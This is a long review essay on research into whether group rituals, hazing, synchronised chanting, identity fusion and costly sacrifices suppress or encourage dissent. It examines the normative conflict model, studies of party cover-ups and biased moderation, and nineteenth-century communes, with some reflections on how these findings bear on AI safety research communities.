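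Whitehouse and Lanman, however, have shared ordeals in mind, whereas each participant here went through the induction alone, at the hands of people who hadn't suffered anything themselves. Recruits who had acted like dogs side by side might have backed one another against the older students, so the same tasks could have produced more disagreement. The participants were also newcomers giving opinions on something they had no reason to care about, unlike a researcher with ten years in a field who hears a colleague say something she thinks is false.

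It's also unclear how the embarrassing tasks affected the men. By the end, those who had performed them rated the experience as no more embarrassing than the others did (3.00 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). They may have got over the embarrassment by then, or been too proud to admit it.

The kind of ordeal could matter as well. Keating and colleagues also surveyed 269 members of sports teams, fraternities, sororities and singing groups. Members who described their initiation as embarrassing and strange tended to see a bigger gap in power between leaders and newcomers. Those who described it as painful and challenging saw a slightly smaller gap, which the researchers had not expected. Both associations were weak, and the second was only marginally significant. Still, if perceived power helps make people conform, humiliating them might silence them more than working them hard. Researchers'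 ordeals are more often hard work, such as staying up all night before a deadline, than humiliation.

### Chanting in unison

Rituals often include marching, singing or chanting, which are usually painless. Psychologists use the term "synchrony" for moving or speaking in time with other people. In *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony*, Gelfand, Caluori and colleagues (2020) review a large literature, including several meta-analyses, in which synchrony tends to increase cohesion and cooperation. If synchrony also reduces dissent, groups without ordeals may lose internal criticism too.

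In some of the experiments they review, people who had moved in synchrony were more likely to copy the majority's choice of product instead of following their own taste. They were also more likely to agree to blast a stranger with noise, and to obey an experimenter who told them to grind up live pill bugs. Of these results, the product choices are closest to group conformity. Obeying an experimenter differs from agreeing with one's peers, and the participants weren't giving up any belief that mattered to them.

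Gelfand and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 149 people in 42 small groups walked around a campus for seven or eight minutes, either in step with the experimenter or at their own pace. Each group then wrote a story together. Two raters, who didn't know which groups had walked in step, judged the in-step groups' stories less creative (p = 0.04), with more typical characters and less innovative plots. Both sets of stories were about equally long and complex. Because there were few groups and the p-value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

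The second experiment is more important because one member of each group had a reason to disagree. In 80 groups of three or four, members spent six minutes chanting one-syllable words. Some groups chanted the same words in unison, while in others each person chanted different words. Each group then had to choose between companies. The experimenters had given one randomly chosen member fuller information than the others, so that person had grounds for a minority opinion that the group would benefit from hearing.

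| What the informed member did | Chanted the same words | Chanted different words |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the extra information | 44.7% | 78.6% |
| Argued for their own choice at least once | 78.9% | 100% |
| Average number of times they repeated the argument | 2.21 | 3.36 |

The percentages correspond to 17 of 38 informed members sharing what they knew after six minutes of chanting in unison, against 33 of 42 in the other groups, which is a large difference for such a short exercise. This experiment comes closest in the literature to the second link of the chain, because the people who kept quiet withheld facts the group needed.

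The chanting study has two weaknesses. First, people in the comparison groups spent six minutes saying different words from everyone around them, which could be good practice at standing apart. Part of the gap may therefore come from those groups speaking up more than usual. A third set of groups that didn't chant at all would have settled this. Second, the results cover what the informed member said, but don't show whether groups in which that member stayed silent went on to pick a worse company. That would also have tested the third link, from less dissent to worse error correction.

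*Joint Action Enhances Cohesion and Positive Affect, but Suppresses Aspects of Creativity* (Mogan, Bulbulia and Fischer, 2019) did include people who took no part. In groups of three, 138 students either marched on the spot for six minutes, in or out of time with one another, or watched a video of other people marching. Those who marched in time felt closer to their group than those who only watched, but not significantly closer than those who marched out of time. If doing almost anything together brings people closer, Gelfand and colleagues' two kinds of chanting may have bonded people about equally, and something else about unison would have to explain the silence.

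Mogan and colleagues expected synchrony to make people less original, but it had no effect on how many uses the students could think of for a newspaper and a paperclip, or on how novel those uses were. The students also tried ten word puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "light", "birthday" and "stick" (the answer is "candle"). Among marchers who had to work together to stay in or out of time, the in-time and out-of-time groups both solved about 3.6 puzzles on average, compared with 5.0 for students who watched. These differences just missed statistical significance. Mogan and colleagues suggest that coordinating with other people may have used up the marchers' attention.

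This doesn't directly contradict the dull stories, because Mogan and colleagues tested people individually. A group whose members all have good ideas can still write an unoriginal story if they keep the odd ones to themselves. Moving in time also doesn't always make a group harmonious. In an experiment described in *Resonance as a Design Strategy for AI and Social Robots*, synchronised groups performed worse on a complicated verbal task, reported more conflict and felt less cohesive.

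Gelfand and colleagues connect synchrony to a broader theory about why some societies have strict norms and punish people who break them, while others are more relaxed. Across 33 nations, those with a history of disasters, disease, scarcity and invasion tended to be stricter. In experiments, reminding people of threats has temporarily made groups stricter. Gelfand and colleagues propose that strict groups coordinate better but are less open to new ideas. They suspect that synchronised ritual spreads under the same conditions and has similar drawbacks, but acknowledge that there is little research on this. One of their few examples is from the Trobriand Islands, where such rituals were most common among people who fished in the dangerous open sea rather than the lagoons.

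On this account, fast consensus might help a group that knows what to do but harm one that is still working that out. A community that believes it faces a catastrophe would feel pressure to coordinate in either case.

### Covering up for the party

None of these experiments measured identity fusion. The best evidence on fusion comes from studies of political supporters. In *Tribalism can corrupt*, Ashokkumar, Galaif and Swann (2019) asked American Democrats and Republicans to imagine discovering that a politician in their own party had committed tax fraud. In one version nobody else knew, and in the other the media had already publicised the fraud. Participants, who had already completed the verbal fusion scale for their party, then rated how strongly they would urge the party to punish the politician publicly, for example by reporting him to federal agents.

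In pooled data from five samples (2,808 people), Ashokkumar and colleagues found that strongly fused party supporters favoured public punishment more when the fraud was already public than when it was secret. Weakly fused supporters made no such distinction. The obvious interpretation is that strongly fused supporters were protecting the party's reputation, which improves when the party denounces a known fraud but suffers when it reveals a secret one.

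The effect was very small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.09 for the interaction between fusion and publicity. The last study, with 678 people, did not find it (p = 0.43). Ashokkumar and colleagues speculate that a new question in that study, about how immoral the fraud was, may have made fused people put morality before the party. If so, the tendency is fragile and may be easy for groups to counteract, but nobody has tested this explanation.

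Fused people were also less protective than this result might suggest. In two of the samples, they were no more inclined than others to spare a politician whose fraud was secret. Fusion made no difference to demands for public punishment in one of these samples and predicted slightly stronger demands in the other. When the fraud was public, fusion predicted stronger demands in both. The first study offers more support for a cover-up, because strongly fused people who were the only ones to know about the fraud preferred to condemn the politician in private. But that finding comes from an exploratory analysis of 228 people, and the overall interaction was only marginally significant.

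The results were more consistent for a more worrying outcome, hiding evidence. In four samples totalling 2,580 people, strongly fused supporters were more willing to destroy or tamper with documents that incriminated the politician, or to urge their party to do so. The standardised coefficient was 0.15, so fusion accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's willingness.

Most participants, though, rejected the cover-up. Asked whether they would personally delete the documents, 69% gave the lowest possible answer, and the average was 1.64 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose to about 3.1, still below the midpoint, when they were asked whether they would urge the party to move the documents to an offline server. Fusion mostly distinguished people who firmly rejected a cover-up from people who rejected it less firmly, much as it did with fighting and dying for one's country.

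Fused people's greater willingness to hide evidence didn't depend on whether the fraud was secret. Ashokkumar and colleagues had expected it to, because there is less reputation to save once the media have the story. In the last study, concern for the party's image statistically explained the link between fusion and hiding evidence. But participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so the analysis can't show what caused what.

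The studies did randomly assign some participants to imagine holding a position of responsibility in the party. Those participants also favoured public punishment more for public frauds than for secret ones, in both of the studies that tested this. Being in charge may therefore make people protective of a group's image, however attached they are to the group. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ashokkumar and Swann compare this to Penn State University, where officials condemned a football coach after his indictment for sexual abuse in 2011. Investigators later found that the officials had known about the abuse and failed to report him. But those officials had careers and lawsuits to consider, unlike participants who imagined a tax fraud for a few minutes.

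These results are about reporting wrongdoing rather than dissent, so they are relevant to error correction mainly when evidence of misconduct is also evidence against a claim, for example if a researcher faked the data behind a famous result.

### Deleting the other side's comments

A second set of studies measured something closer to silencing critics. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about their fusion with a political cause, which was one side of the abortion debate in two studies and one side of the gun debate in the third. Two weeks later, the same people did what looked like an unrelated job moderating an online forum. They read 28 or 40 comments and chose which to remove as inappropriate. The researchers told them that the forum would remove whatever they flagged, and in the two studies where they were asked, participants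 on average had only mild doubts about this.

This is a better design than asking people to imagine a tax fraud, because participants made actual decisions, believed these affected other users, and had no obvious reason to connect them with a questionnaire from two weeks earlier. The table shows the share of comments they deleted. "Strongly fused" means one standard deviation above the average, and "weakly fused" means one below.

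| Study | Strongly fused: opposing comments | Strongly fused: own side's comments | Weakly fused: opposing comments | Weakly fused: own side's comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion (223 people) | 30% | 16% | 21% | 20% |
| Abortion (540 people) | 36% | 19% | 29% | 21% |
| Guns (371 people) | 41% | 29% | 36% | 30% |

In every study, strongly fused people showed more bias in deleting comments. They deleted the other side's comments at a rate 13 to 18 percentage points higher than their own side's, compared with 0 to 8 points for weakly fused people. Comparing these two groups exaggerates the effect across the whole sample, where each additional standard deviation of fusion widened the gap by only 2 to 4 points. The correlation between fusion and deleting opposing comments was between .08 and .13.

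In all three studies, fused people were more biased against opposing comments even when the comments were polite, so they weren't just quicker to take offence at insults. In the third study, the researchers wrote a polite and an abusive version of each comment, and fusion significantly predicted bias only for the polite ones. Politeness still helps critics a great deal, though it doesn't fully protect them. In the second and third studies, participants deleted only 6% to 7% of the polite comments they read, compared with about half of the offensive ones. Each person in those studies saw seven polite comments from either side, and an extra standard deviation of fusion was associated with a difference of at most about a fifth of a comment.

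Fused people weren't clearly more likely to act against the critics themselves. In the second study, participants could ban the user who had posted all the opposing comments, and about one in five did. Fusion raised the odds of a ban by an estimated 17%, but the margin of error ran from a 5% reduction to a 45% increase.

It's also doubtful that fusion itself explains the biased deletion. In the second and third studies, Ashokkumar and colleagues measured six other things, including how certain people were of their opinion, how important the issue was to them, how much they saw it as a moral issue and how much they identified with fellow supporters. Each predicted biased deletion about as well as fusion did. Someone who has never met another gun-control supporter can still be very sure that guns should be restricted. These studies may therefore show that people with strong opinions make biased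 moderators, and provide little evidence about bonds between members.

The biggest obstacle to applying these findings to internal dissent is that participants were deleting comments by anonymous strangers from the opposing side. They might react more mildly to criticism from a fellow member, since fused people are supposed to see other members as something like kin. But they might also react more harshly. People sometimes judge an immoral member of their own group more severely than an equally immoral outsider, which is called the black sheep effect, and a dissenter might look like a traitor in the same way. Political causes are also a poor guide because they exist to defeat an opponent, whereas a research community at least officially wants to know if it's wrong. Some studies have also found that committed members dissent more than others.

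I still expect some of the bias to carry over to communities that argue online, because it appeared on both sides of two different debates. A small bias also matters more when a few moderators decide what thousands of people read, and moderators are presumably more attached to a community than its average reader. In the missing experiment, researchers would show such moderators a polite post by a respected member arguing that the cause itself is a mistake, along with an equally polite post defending it, and see which one they removed.

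## When do the most committed members dissent more?

People who care about a group have more reason to fix its problems than lukewarm members do. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy members of an organisation can either leave or speak up, and that loyalty makes them more likely to speak up. If he was right, ritual bonding could give a group more internal critics, which would reverse the second link of the chain.

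### The normative conflict model

The psychologist Dominic Packer turned a similar idea into a testable theory in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). He accepted the usual finding that people who identify strongly with a group follow its norms more closely, but proposed an exception for members who experience normative conflict, meaning they see a gap between what the group does and some better standard. He expected the exception to apply especially when they think the norm is harming the group.

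The better standard can come from a member's own morals, a profession's code or another group's example. Dahling and Gutworth (2017), in *Loyal rebels?*, imagine a cook who thinks her restaurant should donate food instead of throwing it away, and a sales assistant who sees a competitor treating its customers better.

What members do should then depend on how strongly they identify with the group and whether they think the norm harms it.

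| | Sees no harm in the norm | Thinks the norm harms the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifies strongly** | Loyal conformity: follows the norm because it seems good for the group | Dissent: challenges the norm in order to change it |
| **Identifies weakly** | Indifference or strategic conformity: goes along because it's easy or pays off | Disengagement: pulls away from the group |

Packer later revised the model with Christopher Miners to include the personal risks of speaking up. Their paper *Tough Love* (2014) distinguishes eight outcomes, which Bükün (2021) describes individually in *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent*. A member who identifies strongly with the group and sees harm, but expects serious personal consequences for saying so, may settle for "uneasy conformity". A member who identifies weakly but can't easily leave may dissent for selfish reasons.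 Someone who identifies strongly and sees no harm may still argue the other side because the group would benefit from hearing it.

These additions make the model more realistic but also harder to refute. If a devoted member sees a problem and keeps quiet, this contradicts the original model but fits the revised one, provided the member expected to lose too much by speaking up. Testing that explanation requires a separate measure of what the member expected to lose.

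### Plagiarism, drinking and Obamacare

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports the main early tests, a set of four studies. In the first, people recalled past disagreements with their groups, and those who identified strongly with their group said they had spoken up for its sake. Two experiments then tested whether thinking about harm to the group prompts dissent, and the fourth study examined what people wrote in an online chat room.

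*The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (Packer, 2010) reports figures for a sample that combines some of those participants with others from a second experiment of the same design. The experimenters told 145 University of Toronto students that 84% of their fellow students held a certain view. For some participants, the view was a fairly positive attitude to plagiarism, and for others it was support for limits on free speech on campus. Half the participants then listed ways the view could harm the university as a whole, and half listed ways it could harm individual students. All of them then rated from 1 to 6 how willing they would be to oppose the view publicly, for example in a speech or a letter to the student newspaper.

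Among students who had thought about harm to the university, each extra point of identification (also on a six-point scale) predicted 0.31 points more willingness to dissent. Among those who had thought about harm to individuals, it predicted 0.15 points less, which was not statistically significant. Because the experimenters assigned the two writing tasks at random, the difference between these slopes is good evidence that thinking about the group's welfare changes what committed people are willing to do. But students only reported their willingness, which took a few minutes on a computer, and none of them had to give the speech.

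The chat-room studies came closer to real dissent. In one that Packer describes in the 2010 paper, 33 Ohio State students believed they were discussing campus drinking with three others. The experimenter had written the others' messages, one of which began "drinking rocks!!!". About a third of the students openly disagreed. Identification alone made no difference. The model would predict this, because the study didn't separate students who thought drinking harmed the university from those who didn't. Students who were both open to new ideas and conscientious were the most likely to disagree.

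Packer explains this by saying that dissent requires both a different opinion and the drive to express it. Openness could lead to the different opinion, and conscientiousness could provide the drive. Identification with the group can also provide the drive, but it doesn't guarantee a different opinion. The same personality traits predicted dissent among strong and weak identifiers, which suggests that commitment doesn't simply make members interchangeable. However, the studies had samples of 33, 106 and 145, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between strong and weak identifiers.

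People often keep a view to themselves because they expect no one else to share it. Packer (2009, *Psychological Science*) found that members who identified strongly with their group and were privately worried about a problem spoke up whether or not they expected others to agree. This is probably the most encouraging result for close groups, because the first person to notice a mistake usually can't count on support.

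Strong identifiers' willingness to dissent also depends on whether they are thinking abstractly or concretely. In two experiments, *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* compared people prompted to think abstractly, which tends to bring long-term goals to mind, with people prompted to think concretely. Strong identifiers were more willing to dissent than weak identifiers when thinking abstractly. When thinking concretely, they conformed as much as weak identifiers or more. The proposed explanation is that committed members want both stability now and improvement later, and act on whichever goal is on their minds. A team rushing to finish its safety tests before a company releases a model is presumably thinking concretely, so its most committed members may be less willing to dissent than usual at a time when mistakes would matter most.

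Fear for the group can encourage dissent too. *To dissent and protect* reports two studies of American Republicans who disagreed with their party's usual position, one on Obamacare, the health insurance reform that most Republicans opposed, and the other on sending ground troops overseas to fight terrorism. Strong identifiers were more willing than weak identifiers to voice their disagreement, but only when the party's position made them fear for the party's future. The same pattern appeared in the second study, which manipulated this fear instead of just measuring it.

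The source of the threat probably explains why this finding differs from the evidence that threatened groups make poor decisions and enforce stricter norms. These Republicans feared that their party's own position would harm it, so arguing against that position was a way to protect the party. When the danger comes from outside, uniting behind the group's position can seem like the way to protect it. People in AI safety communities could feel both kinds of fear, since some worry about AI itself and some worry that their own community's strategy is making things worse.

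### Speaking up at work

Organisational researchers use "voice" to mean employees' suggestions or criticism intended to be constructive. In *Voices of Loyal Members*, Jung and Choi (2025) studied 455 cadets at a South Korean military academy. The cadets rated how strongly they identified with the academy. About 15 days later, another cadet in the same company rated how often each of them made recommendations, suggested changes and gave opinions that others disagreed with.

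Cadets who identified more strongly with the academy spoke up more, with a standardised effect of 0.28 after Jung and Choi controlled for support from the academy and relations with commanders. The identification scale includes an item on whether praise for the academy feels like a personal compliment. Cadets who take opinions of the academy personally can therefore be the ones who criticise how it is run.

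However, the academy officially encourages cadets to make suggestions and provides meetings and online boards where they can do so. Jung and Choi didn't ask the cadets whether they thought any norm was harmful, and a proposal for a better cleaning rota would have counted as voice. Earlier research on loyalty and voice was mixed. Jung and Choi cite a meta-analysis in which identification predicted both suggestions and warnings about problems, and a study that found no link between voice and emotional commitment to an employer.

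Dahling and Gutworth thought normative conflict might explain such inconsistencies. They asked 102 students with jobs how strongly they identified with their employer, how much they thought its rules held it back, and how often they broke rules to solve a problem or help a customer. Identification predicted more rule-breaking only among those who saw a lot wrong with the rules. In the last study in *Loyal rebels?*, with working adults, identification went with more rule-breaking only among people whom the conflict made uncomfortable. But an employee who quietly accepts an expired gift voucher hasn't told the company that its policy is wrong. Rule-breaking of this kind may even replace dissent, because employees can get around a bad rule without the company changing it.

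Bükün tested the model twice at Middle East Technical University in Turkey and found no support for its main prediction either time. Among 306 employees, identification mattered less for those who saw more wrong with the university's rules, which is the reverse of what the model predicts. Among 254 students who had read that most of their peers tolerated plagiarism, seeing harm did not change the effect of identification.

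The table shows how much more (or less) dissent or rule-breaking each extra point of identification predicted. The figures for the American and Turkish students are calculated from the published coefficients. The questionnaires differed, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Sample | When people saw more harm to the group | When they saw less |
|---|---|---|
| 145 Toronto students | +0.31 | −0.15 |
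| 102 American students with jobs | +0.23 | −0.09 |
| 306 Turkish university employees | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| 254 Turkish students | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |

(In the Toronto study, "less" means that participants had thought about harm to individuals instead of the university.)

The Turkish employees' result is limited evidence, partly because several questions assumed the norms were harmful. One, for example, asked whether people would avoid obeying norms they found harmful to the university. Even employees content with the actual rules could agree with that. Most did, and the average answer was 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for the most critical employees to score higher. Bükün also suspects that some civil servants were afraid to criticise their employer. Still, these were two of the larger samples, and a few hundred North American students are not enough to support the model.

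### The belief has to come first

In all these studies, commitment encourages people to voice a criticism they already have. The Toronto researchers more or less supplied the criticism by asking students to write down how a norm could harm their university. The Republicans in the studies of fear already disagreed with their party. Outside the laboratory, members have to reach a critical view themselves, and more attached members seem less likely to hold one.

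Among Dahling and Gutworth's 102 students, those who identified more with their employer tended to see less conflict between its rules and better ones (r = −.40). The correlation was −.24 among the Turkish employees and close to zero among the Turkish students. These correlations don't show whether attachment keeps people from noticing problems or noticing problems weakens their attachment. Either way, fewer of the most attached members have a complaint to voice.

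The model can be right about individuals even if committed members as a whole dissent no more than anyone else. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of a group's most committed members think one of its beliefs is doing harm, and 60% of those say so. Then 6% of the committed members dissent. If 30% of the less committed members think the same and 30% of those say so, 9% of them dissent. The study of 102 students found a similar pattern. The most attached students who disliked the rules broke them more, yet across the whole sample identification was almost unrelated to rule-breaking (r = −.07).

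Good leadership could reduce complaints further. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* proposes that ethical leaders give employees less to object to, partly by listening and improving the rules, and partly by persuading people that the rules are legitimate. Improving the rules corrects errors, but persuasion would reduce complaints just as well if a rule were wrong.

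Committed members need to believe something is harmful before they dissent from it, and this condition matters most when the target is a core claim. Toronto students could love their university and object to plagiarism, because plagiarism obviously undermines a university's purpose. Many disputes over AI safety strategy are similar. A researcher who thinks her institute's publications help companies build dangerous systems faster is judging the institute by the community's own core claim, so the more she cares about preventing a catastrophe, the more reason she has to object.

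A colleague who doubts whether the systems are dangerous at all can't appeal to the group's core claim to defend his dissent. He needs another standard that the group accepts, such as getting the facts right or not wasting people's careers. A group that cares about accuracy for its own sake might give him one. If the group values accuracy only as a means of preventing the catastrophe, his doubts are more likely to look like a distraction from the work, or even a danger to it.

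The model therefore explains arguments about strategy better than doubt about a core claim. The norms in its main tests were about plagiarism, free speech, drinking, workplace rules and party policy. Opposition to Obamacare was probably the closest to a core claim, but a party can change its position on health insurance without losing its reason to exist.

### What about fused members?

Most tests of the model measure identification rather than identity fusion. The closest thing to a test with fusion comes from early in Dahling and Gutworth's research, when they were checking their new questionnaire on normative conflict. They gave it to 288 employed Americans along with the seven-item fusion scale, adapted to ask about employers. The correlation was −.43, so the more fused people were with their employer, the less they tended to think its rules were holding it back.

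Dahling and Gutworth didn't examine whether fused employees who did see a problem were more likely to speak up. Their scale may also have measured little more than ordinary attachment, since fusion with an employer correlated at .80 with emotional commitment to it in this sample.

Fused people feel more responsible for their group, so those who became convinced that a norm was harmful might be unusually determined to change it. But fused party supporters were slightly more willing than others to hide a politician's wrongdoing, which suggests that some would protect the group by hiding its problems. A proper test would repeat the Toronto experiment with the fusion scale and let people speak to real fellow members.

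### How a group receives its own critics

Dissent helps a group correct its errors only if somebody takes it seriously. People often accept the same criticism of their group more readily from a fellow member than from an outsider, which psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect. The usual explanation is that an insider's criticism is less threatening to people's sense of who they are. If a well-known safety researcher and a lobbyist for an AI company both say that the field exaggerates its evidence, people in the field would probably take the researcher more seriously.

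In the black sheep effect, people judge a deviant member of their group more harshly than a deviant outsider. *Do ambiguous normative ingroup members increase tolerance for deviants?* explains this with subjective group dynamics theory, which holds that a deviant member damages the group's image and so threatens the other members' identity. In that study, people judged the deviant insider more harshly than a deviant outsider only when they also saw a conforming member who was clearly committed to the group. When the conforming member's commitment was ambiguous, they judged the deviant less harshly. A group might therefore be more tolerant of its critics if a few of its members seem half-hearted.

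The two effects can coexist because people can see a critic as a member who either wants to help or has changed sides. Their view probably depends on how loyal they think the critic is, and critics may badly misjudge how loyal they seem.

Loustau and Young (2026), in *Redefining Loyalty*, studied this gap during the 2024 American presidential election. They screened 3,000 Republicans to find the few who supported the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris. They surveyed this group, Republicans who supported Donald Trump, and Democrats up to three times, from six weeks before the election to two weeks after it. The first survey included 89 Republicans for Harris, 340 Republicans for Trump and 294 Democrats.

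The Harris supporters didn't think of themselves as disloyal. On a six-point scale covering whether they were traitors, had betrayed their party or were true Republicans, they rated themselves 2.3 points more loyal than the Trump supporters rated them. They also considered themselves more Republican than the Trump supporters did, by 41 points out of 100. Both sides felt warmer towards people they thought were loyal to the party, but they disagreed about who those people were.

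Trump supporters felt no warmer towards the dissenters than towards Democrats. This seems to conflict with the intergroup sensitivity effect, but participants weren't responding to a particular criticism, and voting for the other party's candidate goes well beyond criticism. How strongly participants identified with the party made no significant difference to their reactions, whereas some research on the black sheep effect would predict that the strongest Republicans would react most harshly to the dissenters.

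The dissenters' feelings complicate their claim to loyalty, because they felt 77 points warmer towards Democrats than towards Trump-supporting Republicans, on a scale from −100 to 100. Loustau and Young suggest that they may have been loyal to what they took to be the party's principles while rejecting its leader. Such critics can sincerely feel loyal even though most other members see them as enemies, and so can people who are fused with a cause but not with the organisation that serves it.

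Threat may also change how people hear a critic's reasons. Six weeks before the election, Republicans on both sides felt warmer towards dissenters whom they saw as putting country before party. A week before it, the same belief went with *less* warmth. Loustau and Young think the approaching contest made putting country first look like betrayal. But over the same five weeks, each side also stopped seeing itself as the one that put country first and began seeing the other side that way. A reversal this large in both groups is surprising, so it would be worth ruling out a mistake in wording or coding before relying on it.

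Bükün cites earlier work suggesting that strong identifiers hold back their criticisms when outsiders could overhear. Much of the discussion in AI safety takes place on public websites, so devoted members may voice doubts in private that they would never post, and the public record would then understate those doubts.

### Does past sacrifice earn a hearing?

A member who has given up a lot for the group has some proof of her loyalty, which ought to help when she criticises it. The evidence on this is indirect. Two officers rated the performance of most of Jung and Choi's cadets. Among cadets who identified strongly with the academy, those who spoke up more got better ratings (a standardised effect of 0.26). Among those who identified less strongly, speaking up was not significantly related to ratings (−0.06). "Less strongly" is relative, because even a cadet one standard deviation below the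 average scored above the midpoint of the identification scale.

The officers hadn't seen the cadets' questionnaires, so if loyalty mattered, the difference must have come from how strong identifiers behaved or spoke. Jung and Choi suggest that such people may use the organisation's language, help out in other ways and save their complaints for serious problems. But a good performance rating doesn't show that anyone took a cadet's advice, and identifying with an academy is not the same as having sacrificed something for it.

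*Rebels with a cause?* studies something closer to sacrifice. In its experiments, people gave more prestige and influence to members who broke the wider community's norms to keep the group's own. Breaking those norms shows allegiance because it risks outsiders' disapproval. But these members earned their influence by conforming to the group, and the experiments don't show whether they could later use it to criticise the group.

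The Republicans for Harris are a discouraging example. Hundreds of former Republican staffers, who could point to their service to the party, helped lead the campaign. The survey covered Republicans for Harris in general, not the staffers specifically, so it can't show whether their service won them any extra respect. But Trump supporters in the survey were warmer towards dissenters they expected to support the party in future.

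Someone who disagrees only about strategy can often give that reassurance. A researcher who left a well-paid job to work on AI risk can say that her community has chosen the wrong approach and promise to keep working on the problem. If she concludes that there is no serious problem, she can't make that promise. Her sacrifice may still persuade people that she is sincere, but it could also make her harder to listen to, because colleagues who gave up the same things would have to ask themselves what their own sacrifices were for.

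## What do costly signals do to who joins, stays and speaks?

If doubters are less likely to join a group and more likely to leave it, fewer members will have objections to raise, so dissent can fall even if no one changes their mind or becomes less willing to speak. Laboratory experiments on ordeals and conformity can't detect this effect, because the experimenters decide who goes through the ordeal and nearly everyone stays until the end.

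### How a sacrifice sorts people

A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because it is too burdensome to be worth faking. Suppose membership of a group is worth B to anyone who joins. A required sacrifice separates the committed from the uncommitted if its burden is less than B for the committed and more than B for the uncommitted.

Suppose membership brings friendship, help and standing worth £1,000 a year, but requires one day a week of work for the group. Committed people enjoy much of the work, so the lost day costs them the equivalent of only £600 a year. Uncommitted people would rather be elsewhere, so it costs them £1,400. The committed gain £400 by joining and the uncommitted would lose £400, so only the committed join. If the group asked for half a day, the costs would be £300 and £700, and both would join. If it asked for two days, the costs would be £1,200 and £2,800,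 and neither would join. The requirement separates committed people from uncommitted people only if it is between about 0.7 and 1.7 days a week.

A sacrifice reveals belief only to the extent that believing makes it feel easier. An indifferent student with empty weekends might easily give up the day, while a devoted mother of three might find it impossible.

The anthropologist Richard Sosis (2003) developed this idea in *Why aren't we all Hutterites?*, named after a Christian group that lives on communal farms. He asked why outsiders don't join religious groups whose members seem to benefit from belonging. His answer is roughly that believers find the ritual demands bearable, while a sceptic would face years of prayer and plain dress that didn't feel worthwhile. The model also suggests why religions require private rituals, which can't signal anything to other members. Private prayer may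 strengthen the belief that makes the public demands easier to bear.

If belief in a cause makes a sacrifice bearable, the sacrifice will deter doubters in particular. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is dangerous may accept a large pay cut to work on the problem, while one who finds the arguments weak would see it as a pure loss. Most people who join will therefore already accept the core claim, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than the same agreement among randomly chosen experts.

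### Strict churches

In the early 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone used similar reasoning to explain why American churches that banned drinking or dancing were often stronger than more lenient ones. Worship is better when the people around you sing, turn up every week and help when someone is ill. That tempts people to enjoy the company and leave the effort to others, which economists call free riding. Strict rules keep many free riders out. They also limit what members can do outside the church, so those who stay put more time into it. In the surveys Iannaccone used, members of strict denominations attended more often and gave more money.

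On this account, the value of membership depends on who else has joined. If screening out free riders raised that value from £1,000 to £1,300 in the example, committed members would gain £700 instead of £400 from the same sacrifice. But if it rose above £1,400, the uncommitted would want to join too, and the group would have to ask for more to keep them out. A strict group may therefore have a reason to become stricter as it succeeds.

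Free riders and critics are different people. Someone who joins only for the benefits has little reason to argue about doctrine, and a group without free riders might argue more, because those who remain care how things turn out. But a costly signal may deter hard-working doubters as well as lazy believers, in which case the group loses critics along with free riders.

### Nineteenth-century communes

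Communes are a good test of the theory because members share the work, so each is tempted to slack. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical records on 83 American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. They counted each commune's costly requirements, such as rituals and rules about food, possessions, sex and contact with outsiders. This count is crude because giving up coffee adds as much to it as giving up sex.

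According to a summary in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, the religious communes with the most demanding requirements outlasted both secular communes and less demanding religious ones. Among secular communes, however, the number of requirements didn't predict survival. In a larger set of communes that Sosis had studied earlier, secular communes were up to four times as likely as religious ones to break up in any given year.

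Sosis explains the difference by arguing that a costly rule holds people together only if they regard it as sacred. A member who believes that God forbids coffee doesn't ask whether the ban improves the harvest, but a member of a secular commune may well ask, and will see the rule as a pointless nuisance if it doesn't help.

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson points out that costly signalling theory isn't specific to religion, so demanding secular communes should also have outlasted undemanding ones. The data don't show this, so either signalling isn't a sufficient explanation or the data couldn't reveal the effect. The second is possible because secular communes typically made fewer demands and didn't last long, which leaves less variation to study. Communes that last also have more time to invent rules and leave records of them, so survival could explain some of the long lists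 of requirements. But that should have produced a correlation between demands and survival among secular communes too.

Religion's advantage may not have lasted either. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, analysed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival, but a commune's size, age and ownership of its land did. They didn't test strictness, so the finding doesn't refute the link between costly signals and survival.

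When ritual and cooperation go together, it's hard to tell whether ritual makes people cooperative or attracts people who already are. In field experiments in Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements), Ruffle and Sosis (2007) found that religious men were more cooperative than religious women or secular members of either sex. Men who took part in collective rituals more often were also more cooperative. Ruffle and Sosis say that either explanation could account for these results.

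The commune study suggests that sacrifices won't hold a secular movement together unless its members can see what the sacrifices are for. That may help the movement correct its errors. A commune that breaks up because its members have decided the scheme doesn't work has found and abandoned a mistake. One that lasts a century has held together, but it may never have examined whether its beliefs are right.

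AI safety communities are secular, but their members' sacrifices may be almost as hard to question as sacred ones, though nobody has tested this. The benefits of these sacrifices can be hard to check. A commune can see within a year whether a new rule has improved the harvest, but someone who works seventy hours a week to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether the extra hours helped.

### Does hazing drive out the half-hearted?

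Some anthropologists think hazing is mainly a filter. A fraternity gives newcomers friends, parties and status almost at once, so it has a reason to find out early who will contribute. If hazing makes the half-hearted quit, it could help the group even if it creates little solidarity.

In *Costly inductions as a commitment-selection strategy*, Cimino, Pollock and Thomas (2024) studied how hazing relates to dropping out of a college fraternity. The study didn't settle the question, and Cimino and Thomas cited it two years later when they judged the evidence for every major theory of hazing to be thin. Longer-term evidence isn't encouraging for the commitment-selection theory either. A survey of 285 alumni of a Black fraternity found no significant link between going through traditional pledging and remaining an active member later in life.

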